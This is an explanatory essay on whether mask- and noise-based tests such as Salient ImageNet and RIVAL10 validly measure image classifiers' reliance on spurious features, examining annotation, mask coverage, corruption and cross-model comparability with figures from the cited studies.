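# Validity threats in mask- and noise-based tests of spurious feature reliance

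## What the tests do and the four premises behind them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not restrict it to using the object that the label names. If most photographs of ducks show water, the network may come to rely on water to predict "duck". It then does well on photographs like those it trained on but fails where the cue is absent or appears with a different object. This can do harm in medicine. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) cites a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to tell hospital systems apart, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and did badly on X-rays from other hospitals.

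Accuracy on ordinary photographs does not reveal whether a network relies on spurious features, so researchers corrupt one marked region of each image and measure how far accuracy falls. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this with a standard ResNet-50 and the class "drake", the male duck. The network classifies 95.4% of clean drake photographs correctly. Adding noise to either of two regions outside the bird, such as the water, lowers accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while equally strong noise on any of three regions of the bird, such as the head, lowers it by at most 4.6. Each figure is based on 65 photographs, so a fall of 41.5 points means 27 more errors. Singla and Feizi conclude that for this class the network relies mostly on things other than the duck.

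They call a visual attribute *core* for a class if it is always part of the object that the label names, and *spurious* if it tends to occur with the object but is not part of it. At first they told labellers that an attribute was spurious if removing it left the label unchanged, but the labellers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisably a dog. An attribute can be core for some classes and spurious for others. For example, a mountain is spurious for "Alpine ibex" and core for "volcano".

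*Core* and *spurious* describe the object, while *reliance* describes the network. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change its predictions. A network can ignore a core feature and rely on a spurious one, and this is not always a mistake. Singla and colleagues show an image in which a matchstick lies mostly outside the frame, and a network identified it correctly because of the flame.

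### How Salient ImageNet marks the regions

ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for this kind of research, has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training images each. Outlining every attribute by hand would cost too much, so Singla and Feizi used a second network to find the regions. This network is also a ResNet-50, but it is *robust*, meaning it was trained on images with small perturbations chosen to cause as much error as possible, so small alterations do not easily change its output. Earlier researchers had found that single neurons in the penultimate layer of such networks often respond to something a person can name, such as wires or the ground. Singla and Feizi call each of these neurons a *neural feature*. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them, and its last layer computes each class's score as a weighted sum of their activations.

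The weighted sum supplies a way to choose which neurons to inspect. For a class i, Singla and Feizi take the training images that the robust model assigns to i, average the activation of each neuron j over them, and multiply by the weight that connects the neuron to the class:

importance of j for i = (mean activation of j) × (weight from j to i)

For each class, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the five neurons with the highest importance. Five workers reviewed each class-neuron pair. They saw the five images that activate the neuron most, heat maps of where it responds, and altered copies that exaggerate whatever activates it. They then decided whether the neuron focused on the main object, a separate object or the background. The feature counted as core if a majority chose the main object, and as spurious if a majority chose either of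 the other answers. Of the 1,160 pairs from 232 classes, 1,000 were judged core and 160 spurious, and the spurious ones fell in 93 classes. All five features were judged spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

The region comes from the neuron's *activation map*, a coarse grid of responses, and is not drawn by hand. Singla and Feizi rescale this map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and use it as a soft *mask*, whose values can fall anywhere in that range and determine which pixels to corrupt and how strongly. They do this for the 65 images of the class that activate the neuron most strongly, about 5% of the class. As a check, workers compared the heat maps of the five strongest and the five weakest images in each set of 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, a majority thought that both groups showed the same attribute.

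A *saliency map* is a heat map meant to show which parts of an image the tested model's output depends on. Researchers compute it from that model, often from its gradients. It looks much like an activation map, but an activation map shows only where one neuron of the annotating model responds.

With the mask in hand, the corruption is one line:

x + σ(z ⊙ m)

Here x is the image, z is random Gaussian noise of the same size, m is the mask, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and σ sets the noise strength, which is 0.25 in the drake test. The noise is added at nearly full strength where the mask is near 1, and the image hardly changes where it is near 0. Singla and Feizi decided against painting the region black because their test models had never trained on photographs with blacked-out regions. Such a photograph is an *out-of-distribution input*, an image unlike the training images, and accuracy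 could fall because the image is unfamiliar. Gaussian noise also occurs in real cameras, and it does less damage than blacking out if the mask is slightly wrong.

The procedure yields an accuracy drop for each feature, as with the drakes, and two summary scores for each model. The scores' names are easy to mix up because each refers to the region left clean. *Core accuracy* is accuracy with noise on the spurious region, and *spurious accuracy* is accuracy with noise on the core region. A model that uses the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. For the four standard networks that Singla and Feizi tested, accuracy fell by similar amounts whether the noise was on the core or the spurious region. At the level of individual features, ResNet-50 had 34 classes in which noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region.

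### The larger dataset and the hand-drawn one

In 2022 Singla and colleagues extended the labels to all 1,000 classes. The resulting dataset, Salient ImageNet-1M, has 5,000 class-feature pairs, of which 4,370 are core and 630 are spurious. At least one spurious feature appears in 357 classes. In their revised test, they build a mask for only the core region, widen it, and treat everything outside it as non-core. The Salient Imagenet website lists 6,405,835 masks, exactly five for each of the dataset's 1,281,167 images.

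In RIVAL10, people drew the masks. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) grouped 26,484 images from 20 ImageNet classes into ten broader classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Crowd workers marked which of 18 attributes, including beaks, wheels, wings and floppy ears, each image shows. They then outlined those attributes, and each image also has a mask of the whole object. Workers had to pass a test before each stage, and the researchers slipped in images with known answers. On those images, the workers' outlines overlapped the reference outlines by 0.745 on average (the area two outlines share divided by the area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match).

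The RIVAL10 test adds noise to either the object or everything around it, at seven strengths and ten times at each. Its masks are binary, so each pixel is either foreground or background. These categories usually correspond to core and spurious, but they don't classify particular attributes as core or spurious. Because the ten classes are not ImageNet's, Moayeri and colleagues also had to fit a new final layer to every network before testing it.

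| Dataset | Classes | Images for testing | Source of the masks | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet (2021) | 232 | 52,521 | Neurons of a robust ResNet-50 | 4 |
| Salient ImageNet-1M (2022) | 1,000 | 226,946 | Neurons of a robust ResNet-50 | 42 |
| RIVAL10 (2022) | 10 | 5,308 | Crowd workers | 17 |

The Salient ImageNet test images all come from ImageNet's training set, so most of the networks had already trained on them, and RIVAL10 also overlaps with ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this but say they aim to learn what information a network uses, not how accurate it is on new images. That seems fair, though it leaves open whether a network uses the same cues in images it has not trained on.

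These datasets are from 2021 and 2022, but researchers still draw on them. *Corner Cases* (2025), which studies how the size and position of objects affect ImageNet models, lists Salient ImageNet among the resources on spurious features. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) adopts Salient ImageNet's division into core and non-core features.

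### From a fall in accuracy to reliance

Singla and colleagues state the reasoning behind all these tests in two sentences. If a model does not use the content of a region, adding noise there should have no effect. So if noise there lowers accuracy, the model does use the region. The second sentence follows logically from the first, so any doubt must be about the first. A network might not use the water in a photograph, yet still misclassify the photograph when noise is added to the water.

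Singla and Feizi's appendix has some evidence against that worry. The robust model's neuron 925 is a spurious feature of several classes, and it almost certainly detects water, since the classes include drake, hippopotamus, black swan, American coot and red-breasted merganser. Adding noise to the neuron's region lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 41.5 points on drakes and 27.7 on hippopotamuses, but by only 3 to 5 on the other three. If noisy water alone were enough to cause the large drops, accuracy on black swans should fall sharply too. A natural explanation for the drop on drakes is that the network relies on water to recognize them.

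The same appendix shows that the result can depend on how the noise is scaled. Since the mask multiplies the noise, a larger region receives more of it in total. On the drakes, the total (measured as the square root of the summed squares over all pixels) was 47 and 55 for the two spurious regions, and 29, 33 and 37 for the three core regions. When Singla and Feizi strengthened the noise on the core regions to make the totals equal, the core drops rose to between 7.7 and 16.9 points, still well below 41.5. For two other birds, the correction reverses the result. The core drop becomes larger than the spurious one, at 41.5 points against 27.7 on coucals and 38.5 against 21.5 on jacamars. Singla and Feizi report similar trends after the correction, which is true of drakes but not of these two. Neither version of the comparison is neutral, because equal strength per pixel gives the larger region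 more total noise, and equal totals give the smaller region stronger noise per pixel.

These questions are about *validity* in the sense psychologists gave the word when they began to test things they could not observe directly, such as personality. A test is valid if its score measures what people say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence about validity. One of their recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon of interest, which for the tests described here would mean measuring reliance without measuring tolerance of noise.

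Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat validity as a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, so that one score can support a modest conclusion and fail to support an ambitious one. They write the inference as M(F) ∧ A → I: measurements M on a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the conclusion I. They borrow the picture of a bridge whose spans are the steps of the argument, where one failed span is enough to bring the conclusion down. For mask- and noise-based tests, M is the set of accuracies under corruption and I is a statement about reliance. The assumptions come to four:

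1. Annotation: the labelled feature matters to the tested model.
2. Coverage: the mask covers that feature and little else.
3. Removal: the corruption takes away the feature's information and changes nothing else.
4. Comparability: equal scores mean equal reliance in different models.

Annotation is a premise because the labels do not come from the network under test. Singla and Feizi chose five neurons per class for their importance to the robust model, and a standard ResNet-50 or a transformer may use other cues. If it does, a small drop on the labelled region does not prove that the network avoids spurious features, since the cues it uses may have no mask. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their core accuracy is incomplete because their method may not find every spurious attribute. They also found more spurious features ranked fourth and fifth by importance than ranked higher, so a longer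 list would probably have included more. Heat maps cannot capture cues without a location, such as a person's gender. RIVAL10 needs no annotating model, but its background mask combines everything that is not the object, so a drop there cannot be attributed to a particular cue such as water without further work.

A mask can cover too much or too little. If the mask for the water around a duck extends over the bird's outline, the noise also corrupts the bird, and the resulting drop in accuracy is wrongly attributed to the water. A mask that is too small leaves enough clean water for the network to keep using, so the measured drop is too low. Singla and Feizi accept that their masks may not cover an attribute completely. Singla and colleagues later found spurious masks that also covered much of the object, so they rebuilt the non-core mask as the complement of the core mask.

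The removal premise is hard to reconcile with the reason for using noise. Singla and Feizi chose σ = 0.25 because it preserves the content of the image, and they say one would therefore expect the prediction to stay the same. But if the noise leaves the water clearly visible, the 41.5 points measure how the network responds to noisy water, which is related to but different from how it would respond without water. Stronger corruption removes more of the content but also adds more that is foreign to the image. In the extreme case, where a region is blacked out or filled in, the network can respond to the replacement rather than the loss, which Kang and colleagues and others call missingness bias.

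The first three premises are enough for a claim about one network and one class, such as "this ResNet-50 relies on water to recognise drakes". The fourth, comparability, is needed for claims that compare networks, such as Singla and colleagues' conclusion from 42 models that transformers are more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks. A network that tolerates noise well loses little accuracy wherever the noise lands, so the gap between its core and spurious accuracy is small whichever features it relies on. Both 2022 papers try to correct for this with a relative sensitivity score, which divides the gap by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy.

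Rankings can also be more reliable than the scores they are based on. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite ImageNet as an example. When researchers rebuilt its test set using the original procedure, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their order stayed the same. A flaw that affects every model's score equally doesn't change the ranking, and an inaccurate mask might be such a flaw. Noise is less likely to be one, because a network's response to noise and the similarity of its features to those of a robust ResNet-50 both depend on its architecture and training, which these rankings are meant to compare.

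## Whether features labelled in one robust model matter to other models

The masks in Salient ImageNet come from one robust ResNet-50, but researchers use them to test dozens of other networks. These tests are valid only if the other networks use much the same visual attributes, which the labelling procedure does not ensure.

### How the annotating model decides what people label

Crowd workers judge only the neurons that rank highest on what Singla and Feizi call neural feature importance, the product of a neuron's mean activation and its class weight. This product is the neuron's average contribution to the class score. Both factors come from the annotating model, so the ranking does not depend on the network being tested.

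The annotating model is also a fairly weak classifier. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues measured its accuracy on ImageNet's test images at 57.9%, against 81% to 87% for three standard networks trained on the same data. The standard networks must be using information in these photographs that the annotating model does not.

Five neurons per class are too few to catch every spurious feature, and results in Singla and Feizi's appendix suggest that the missed ones matter. The appendix lists 44 spurious features by rank, with the accuracy a standard ResNet-50 loses when noise covers each one. The average loss is 22 points at rank one and 21 at rank five, and between 21 and 25 at every rank. Singla and Feizi do not say how they chose these examples. Still, if fifth-ranked features matter to a standard network as much as first-ranked ones, the sixth and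 seventh probably matter too. Losses for individual features vary a lot. Covering the top-ranked feature for "bullet train" lowers accuracy by 1.5 points, or one photograph in 65, while covering a fifth-ranked feature for "sandbar" lowers it by 60 points.

Ranking by the mean also disadvantages cues that appear in a minority of images. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs, and part of a feeder in another 15%. If a neuron added 5 points to the hummingbird score only when a whole feeder was visible, its mean contribution would be 0.75, and it would rank below a neuron that added 1 point to every photograph.

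Their alternative is to multiply activations by weights as before, subtract the class mean, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of neurons whose contributions vary most across images. In the annotating model, the top five combinations for "hummingbird" picked out varied groups of photographs, while the top five neurons picked out similar ones and missed the bird feeder. The annotating model does rely on bird feeders, as well as on graffiti for "freight car" and foliage for "koala". Salient ImageNet lacks all three cues, so its labels are incomplete even for the model that supplied them.

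### What the crowd validation checked

Singla and colleagues checked the masks when they extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes. For each of the 5,000 class-feature pairs, they took the 260 images that activate the neuron most, a fifth of the class. They drew 15 of these, including the five with the weakest response, and arranged the heat maps in three panels from strong to weak. Five workers then judged whether the panels focused on the same attribute. The paper gives the pass mark as a majority in one place and as four workers out of five in another. The pass rate was 96.48% for core pairs (4,216 of 4,370) and 86.83% for spurious pairs (547 of 630).

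Spurious features failed nearly four times as often as core ones. But the noise tests use only the 65 strongest images per pair, where the maps should be more consistent. In the earlier study of 65 images, 95% of spurious features passed. So inconsistent maps are probably a modest problem for the tests.

But the workers judged only consistency. The annotating model's activations determined which images they saw, and the heat maps showed where that model's neurons responded. The study used none of the tested networks, so a pair could pass unanimously even if no other network used the attribute.

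### Ignored features and missing ones

When researchers apply labels from one network to another, the second network may not use a labelled feature, or it may use an unlabelled one.

If a network ignores a labelled spurious feature, adding noise to that feature barely affects the network's accuracy, and the test correctly indicates that the network does not rely on it. The test is less reliable when the network ignores a labelled core feature. For example, if the mask covers a sloth's claws but the network recognises sloths by the face, noise in the masked region barely affects accuracy, and the network appears to hardly use the animal.

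The effect of a missing label depends on the version of the test. The 2021 version adds noise only to labelled spurious regions, so an unlabelled cue stays clean and core accuracy comes out too high. The 2022 version adds noise to everything outside the core mask, including unlabelled cues. However, the noise also covers any part of the object that the network uses but the core mask leaves out, such as the sloth's face. The test counts the resulting errors as reliance on spurious features, and core accuracy comes out too low. The widened core mask should reduce this problem.

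These mismatches could bias comparisons between networks, because they may be more common in networks that less closely resemble the annotating model. In the 2022 version, they raise spurious accuracy and lower core accuracy, which shrinks the relative sensitivity score. Singla and colleagues report low scores for transformers, which differ from any ResNet in architecture, so annotation error could account for some of that result. It is unlikely to be the main cause, though, because supplying the labels gave no visible advantage to the robust ResNet-50 with the annotating model's own training settings. That network scores only 0.31, below the standard ResNet-50's 0.46.

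The labels also determine which classes the 2022 test includes. Workers judged all five features spurious for 15 classes, so these classes have no core mask and the test leaves them out. These are also the classes where the annotating model's leading features are least related to the object.

A large drop is informative without the annotation premise. If a network loses 60 points when noise is added to a region, it responds to that region under noise, whichever network produced the mask. The premise matters when the drop is small or when someone averages over many features to compare models.

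### Why a robust model may be a poor guide

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that standard networks use patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot see, and that adversarial training suppresses these patterns. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) illustrates this by adjusting a photograph of one class until a network's penultimate layer responds almost as it does to a photograph of another class. With a robust network, the adjusted picture visibly takes on parts of the target, such as the fins and texture of a fish. With a standard network, it still looks like the original photograph. The penultimate layer of a standard network therefore responds strongly to changes that crowd workers could not have noticed or labelled as core or spurious.

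Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that robust networks also resemble one another more than standard networks do. One robust ResNet-50 is therefore a plausible stand-in for other robust networks, but most of the networks under test are standard. Klabunde and colleagues confirmed the resemblance on ImageNet with four measures of similarity between penultimate layers. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, only one of the four measures rose reliably with robustness when the inputs were ordinary images.

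They also found that robust networks' predictions agreed less often as robustness increased, and they traced the disagreement to the last layer. Retraining that layer brought the predictions closer together. This complicates the use of neural feature importance, because one of its two factors is a last-layer weight. Two robust networks could have very similar penultimate layers and still have different top-five features for a class.

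Klabunde and colleagues compare networks only at equal levels of robustness, but the annotation premise concerns a robust network and a standard one. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) includes that comparison, on CIFAR-10. It measures how much two networks are insensitive to the same changes in an image. Pairs of adversarially trained networks score high even when their architectures differ, but the scores drop when one of the pair had standard training. All four architectures in the experiment are convolutional, so it does not cover transformers.

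Geirhos and colleagues also warned in 2023 that pictures generated to show what a neuron detects can mislead viewers. Salient ImageNet's workers saw pictures of this kind, the altered copies that exaggerate whatever activates the neuron, but seem to have made little use of them. Their instructions were to consult the copies only when the heat map covered several objects. Singla and Feizi counted more than 1,200 uses of "highlighted", the word for the heat maps, in the workers' written reasons, and 29 of "amplified", the word for the altered copies. The labels therefore depend mostly on the heat maps.

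All this is reason to expect standard networks to use features that the robust model doesn't, but there is a fair amount of evidence that they use the robust model's features too.

### Photographs with the cue and without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues in a robust network and then tested other classifiers on real photographs, without noise or masks. Their robust network was a different ResNet-50 from the one used for Salient ImageNet. For each class, they took the 128 combinations of neurons that vary most and generated a picture for each by starting from plain grey and maximizing the combination's contribution to the class score. They kept the ten combinations whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A researcher marked a combination as spurious if the picture showed mainly some other object, the five most activating training images all contained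 that object, and the heat maps fell mostly outside the class object. A second person checked every combination marked as spurious, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

The paper calls these *harmful* spurious features, meaning that the cue alone is enough to trigger the class. To verify this, Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in OpenImages for ones with the cue but not the object. For "hummingbird", they checked the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust network classified as hummingbirds. Of these, 77 had no hummingbird in them and led three standard networks to make the same mistake. For "freight car", where the cue is graffiti, the number was 179.

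They built a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, from 100 of the features, with 75 photographs for each. They score a network by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network assigns a higher probability for the class to a genuine photograph of that class than to a photograph with only the cue. A network that does not rely on the cue should score 1, and a score of 0.5 means that the network does not separate the two groups.

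| Network | Training data | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the cues | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 behind Salient ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.651 |
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 (transformer) | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

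Every network scores below 1, even though none of the photographs contain the object. A high average can also hide frequent errors. ConvNeXt-L with the larger training set reaches 0.93 on "quill", where the cue is handwriting, yet it still labels more than 70% of the quill-free photographs as quills. Scores improve with ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes, which suggests that networks learn these cues because the smaller dataset has no separate classes for them. ImageNet-21k has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so training on it encourages a network to distinguish them from flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas.

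The comparison between networks needs more caution because each photograph was selected for fooling at least two classifiers among a robust ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101, EfficientNet-B5 and ConvNeXt-B. Only the ResNet-50 is robust, so every photograph fools at least one standard network. The informative results come from networks not used in the selection, such as ViT-B and VOLO-D5, and they do support transfer. But all four selecting networks are convolutional. Photographs that fool convolutional networks may be easier for transformers, which could partly explain ViT-B's lead over ConvNeXt-L. The robust networks' very low scores have a similar problem, since a robust network both found the cues and ranked the photographs.

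In the same paper, Neuhaus and colleagues use the robust network's spurious combinations to repair other networks. For each combination, they find the direction in the other network's penultimate layer that rises and falls with it across the class's training images, and remove that direction's positive contribution to the class score. The repair raises the AUC of Salient ImageNet's robust model from 0.651 to 0.764. It raises ViT-B's from 0.850 to 0.859 and VOLO-D5's from 0.882 to 0.907, with almost no change in accuracy on ordinary photographs. The other networks thus contain some counterpart to the robust model's cue, but removing it helps them much less. Their AUCs were already higher, which left less room for improvement, and the directions found in them may also match the robust model's combinations only loosely.

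The same work shows that Salient ImageNet misses many spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues report that it has none for 46 of the 100 classes in their dataset. This count is slightly too high, because the appendices of the two Salient ImageNet papers show spurious features for at least two of the 46 (bullet train and hamper), but even 44 would be a large share of the classes.

The noise tests measure something slightly different from all of this. Graffiti alone can make a network predict "freight car" even if the network also recognises a clean freight car easily. The graffiti would then fool the network in Spurious ImageNet, but adding noise to the graffiti in freight car images would not lower its accuracy.

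### Do other networks struggle with the same classes?

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) come closer to the noise tests in *Spuriosity Rankings*, because they use Salient ImageNet's own labels. For each of the 357 classes with a spurious feature, they sort ImageNet's validation photographs by how strongly the annotating model's spurious neurons respond. They compare a network's accuracy on the ten photographs with the strongest response and the ten with the weakest. All 89 networks they tested were 10 to 30 points less accurate on the photographs where the cue was weak.

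They also asked whether different networks have large gaps in the same classes. The correlation between two networks' class-by-class gaps averages 0.69 over all pairs. It is lowest for zero-shot CLIP models, which learned from captioned images and choose a class by comparing the photograph with a text description. One would expect this if networks learn their cues from the training data, as Wang and colleagues conclude.

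The correlation probably overstates how far networks share cues. All the networks are tested on the same 20 photographs per class, and a photograph of an otter without water may be hard for other reasons, such as the animal being small or partly hidden. Bad labels would also affect every network. In 15.7% of the classes, networks do worse when the cue is strong. For "car wheel" they do 54.2 points worse, because the photographs with the strongest cue show whole cars. In the five classes where this drop is largest, 80% of the photographs with a strong cue contain several objects, against 8% of those with a weak one. Networks can give the same answers on such photographs without using the same cue to recognise a car wheel.

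### The sloth and the water buffalo

The appendix to Salient ImageNet-1M allows a more direct check. For each of 43 spurious features, Singla and colleagues list how much accuracy four networks lose when noise covers the feature, measured on the 65 photographs that show it most strongly. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B7 are convolutional. ViT-B/32 and CLIP ViT-B/32 share a transformer architecture, which divides the image into patches, but the CLIP model was trained on captioned images. The table gives the losses in percentage points for a few of the classes.

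| Class | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B7 | ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-toed sloth | 64.6 | 24.6 | 4.6 | 67.7 |
| Water buffalo | 58.5 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| Marmot | 64.6 | 24.6 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| Mountain tent | 47.7 | 10.8 | 20.0 | 75.4 |
| Horse cart | 3.1 | 1.5 | 9.2 | 24.6 |
| Mean of all listed features | 37.6 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 37.8 |

(The CLIP mean covers 42 features, since one caption omits CLIP. Two others name ViT-B/32 twice, and the order of the networks implies that the first of the two figures is CLIP's.)

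On the sloths, noise causes 42 extra errors for ResNet-50 and 3 for ViT-B/32. The transformer may still use the feature. ResNet-50 loses more accuracy than ViT-B/32 on 42 of the 43 features, and also when the noise is on the object. Over the whole test set, noise on the core region lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 34.6 points and ViT-B/32's by 13.0, a ratio of 2.7. The ratio of their mean losses on the listed spurious features is similar, at 3.1. Most of the difference between the two networks could therefore come from the transformer's greater tolerance of noise anywhere in the image.

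But tolerance can't easily explain the contrast between the two animals. The noise is equally strong in both cases, yet ViT-B/32 loses 4.6 points on sloths and 41.5 on water buffalo, while ResNet-50 loses about 60 on both. The transformer may use the labelled feature for water buffalo and not for sloths, or it may recognise sloths so confidently that it can lose a cue and still be right. Adding noise to the core region of the same sloth photographs would help to decide between these explanations, but the appendix does not give that result.

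Architecture predicts the accuracy losses poorly. EfficientNet-B7 is convolutional, like the annotating model, but loses about as little as ViT-B/32. CLIP ViT-B/32 is a transformer with different training data, yet it loses as much as ResNet-50. On the sloths, its accuracy falls from 67.7% to zero. General fragility does not seem to explain CLIP's losses, because noise on the core region lowers its accuracy by only 17.3 points, half as much as it lowers ResNet-50's. This is good evidence that at least some of the labelled features matter to a network very unlike the one that supplied them.

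Singla and colleagues give no rule for choosing the 43 features from the 630 in the dataset, so the 43 may not be typical. ResNet-50 loses a mean of 37.6 points when noise is added to one of these features, but only 7.8 points over the whole test set when noise is added to everything outside the core region. The 7.8 average includes many classes without any known spurious feature, but the difference is still large. If Singla and colleagues picked features on which ResNet-50 does badly, the other networks would look better on them because of the selection alone, and the count of 42 out of 43 would mean little.

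Wang and colleagues avoid the selection problem by testing all 5,000 class-feature pairs on ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. They turned the region grey, blurred it, or cut it into patches and rotated each patch, instead of adding noise. The two networks' losses correlate at 0.724. Agreement was weakest for the rotated patches, where DeiT-S often lost almost nothing and ResNet-50 lost more. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the known tolerance of transformers for rearranged patches, so here too a small drop may reflect the corruption more than the feature. The correlation also mainly reflects core features, which make up 87% of the pairs. It supports the view that labels from the annotating model are relevant to a transformer, but is weaker evidence about the spurious labels in particular.

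### Looking for shared concepts inside the networks

An accuracy drop reflects both what a network uses and how well it copes with corruption. Researchers can also compare networks' internal activations on clean images. One such method, Rosetta Neurons (2023), looks for image regions where neurons in different models respond together. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends this approach with sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express another network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. People can often recognise a single visual concept in an entry. Earlier work fitted a separate sparse autoencoder to each model, whereas the 2025 method fits them jointly across several vision models so that the models share one set of concepts.

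If the annotating model and a tested network were included in the same fit, a researcher could check whether the water detector behind the drake masks has a counterpart in the tested network before adding any noise. A missing counterpart would be a reason to discount a small drop. Finding a counterpart would not show that the tested network relies on water, because a network can represent water and give it no weight for "drake". The calculation would also have to include the tested network's last-layer weights, which neural feature importance leaves out.

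## Whether the mask covers the feature and only the feature

Even if a tested network uses the feature that the annotating model found, the noise must land on that feature and not on whatever is next to it. An activation map shows only roughly where the feature is.

### A grid of 49 cells

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a map of only 7 by 7 values for each neuron. Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph makes it look smooth, but it still contains only 49 values, each covering about 32 by 32 pixels. Even this rough location is right only if each value depends on the pixels beneath it, which is not guaranteed.

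Masks fit thin features worst. A wire 4 pixels thick that runs straight across the photograph needs a mask at least one row of cells high, so at least seven eighths of the masked area is not wire. Singla and Feizi show a photograph in which the heat map covers both a cougar and some wires, and it is clear only from the altered copy that the neuron responds to the wires. The copy can help a worker label the feature correctly, but it doesn't change the mask, so noise added with that map would fall on the cougar too.

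Larger features have the same problem at their edges. A bird that fills a square of 96 by 96 pixels, offset from the grid by half a cell in both directions, touches 16 cells, but only four of them lie entirely inside the square. The other 12 contain both bird and water.

RIVAL10's hand-drawn attribute outlines allow a direct check. Moayeri and colleagues searched a robust ResNet-50 for the neuron whose GradCAM map best matched each attribute. For neurons in this layer, GradCAM gives the same result as the activation map. The best neuron for dogs' floppy ears had an average overlap above 0.5 with the outlines on new images. If two regions are the same size, an overlap of 0.5 means that a third of each lies outside the other. The neurons in Salient ImageNet probably do worse, since Singla and Feizi chose them for their contribution to the class score, not for how well they matched a feature.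 Moayeri and colleagues also found no strong relation between how strongly a neuron responds and how well its map fits, so taking the 65 images that activate a neuron most strongly doesn't select the best masks.

This imprecision does not overturn the drake result. The network loses at most 4.6 points when noise is placed directly on the bird, so noise spilling over from the water can hardly explain a loss of 41.5 points. Spillage is a more plausible explanation for classes where noise on the object also causes a large loss.

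### Three faults in the first test

When Singla and colleagues extended the dataset in 2022, they listed three faults in the 2021 test. One was that it measured core accuracy only on photographs with a spurious mask and spurious accuracy only on those with a core mask, so the two came from different photographs. In the original dataset, this meant comparing core accuracy on 93 classes with spurious accuracy on 229, and core accuracy used at most 10,400 photographs (65 for each of 160 features). In the larger dataset, it would mean comparing 357 classes with 985.

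The drake figures have a version of this fault. Each loss was measured on the 65 photographs that most strongly activate the neuron for the feature being tested, so the 41.5-point loss for water and the losses for parts of the bird come from different sets of photographs. If the water photographs tend to show small, distant birds, the network has less of the bird to use when noise is added to the water. The difference between the water and bird losses would then be smaller if both tests used the same photographs.

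Spurious masks were also less reliable than core masks, as the crowd validation had shown. The rescaling makes this worse because it sets the highest value in each map to 1, so even a photograph in which the neuron barely responds gets full-strength noise somewhere. Depending on where that noise lands, core accuracy can come out too high or too low.

The remaining fault was that core and spurious masks could overlap. Singla and colleagues show a spurious mask centred on the background that also covers much of the object. Pixels that fall in both masks receive noise in both halves of the test, which pushes the two accuracies together. In the 2021 results, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the core region as from noise on the spurious region. Singla and Feizi took this as a sign that the networks do not distinguish core from spurious features, but overlapping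 masks would produce the same pattern.

### Widening the core mask

The 2022 test uses the same photographs for both accuracies, and each must have at least one core mask. Singla and colleagues merge a photograph's core masks by taking the highest value at each pixel. Since the merged mask often misses part of the object, they then widen it by *dilation*, which replaces each pixel's value with the highest value in a small square around it:

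new m(p, q) = max of m(p + u, q + v), for u and v from −2 to 2

The square is 5 by 5 pixels, so each round moves the edge of the mask outwards by 2 pixels, and 15 rounds move it 30 pixels on every side. Everything outside the mask counts as non-core, and the strength of the noise there is 1 minus the mask value.

Thirty pixels is a lot in a photograph 224 pixels wide. The table shows the effect on a sharp-edged, square core region in the middle of the photograph.

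| Core region (pixels) | Widened region (pixels) | Share of image before | Share after | Left as non-core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 110 × 110 | 5% | 24% | 76% |
| 100 × 100 | 160 × 160 | 20% | 51% | 49% |
| 150 × 150 | 210 × 210 | 45% | 88% | 12% |

In the middle row, the added strip covers 31% of the photograph, more than the object itself. Anything in that strip now counts as core, whether it is the water around a duck or the fingers next to a band aid. The 2021 study labelled fingers as a spurious feature of the band aid class. For the largest object, the test adds noise to little more than the edges of the photograph.

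A margin of about this size makes sense because thirty pixels is just under the width of one cell, and a map can't locate an edge much more precisely than one cell. Without a margin, noise meant for the background would often fall on the object.

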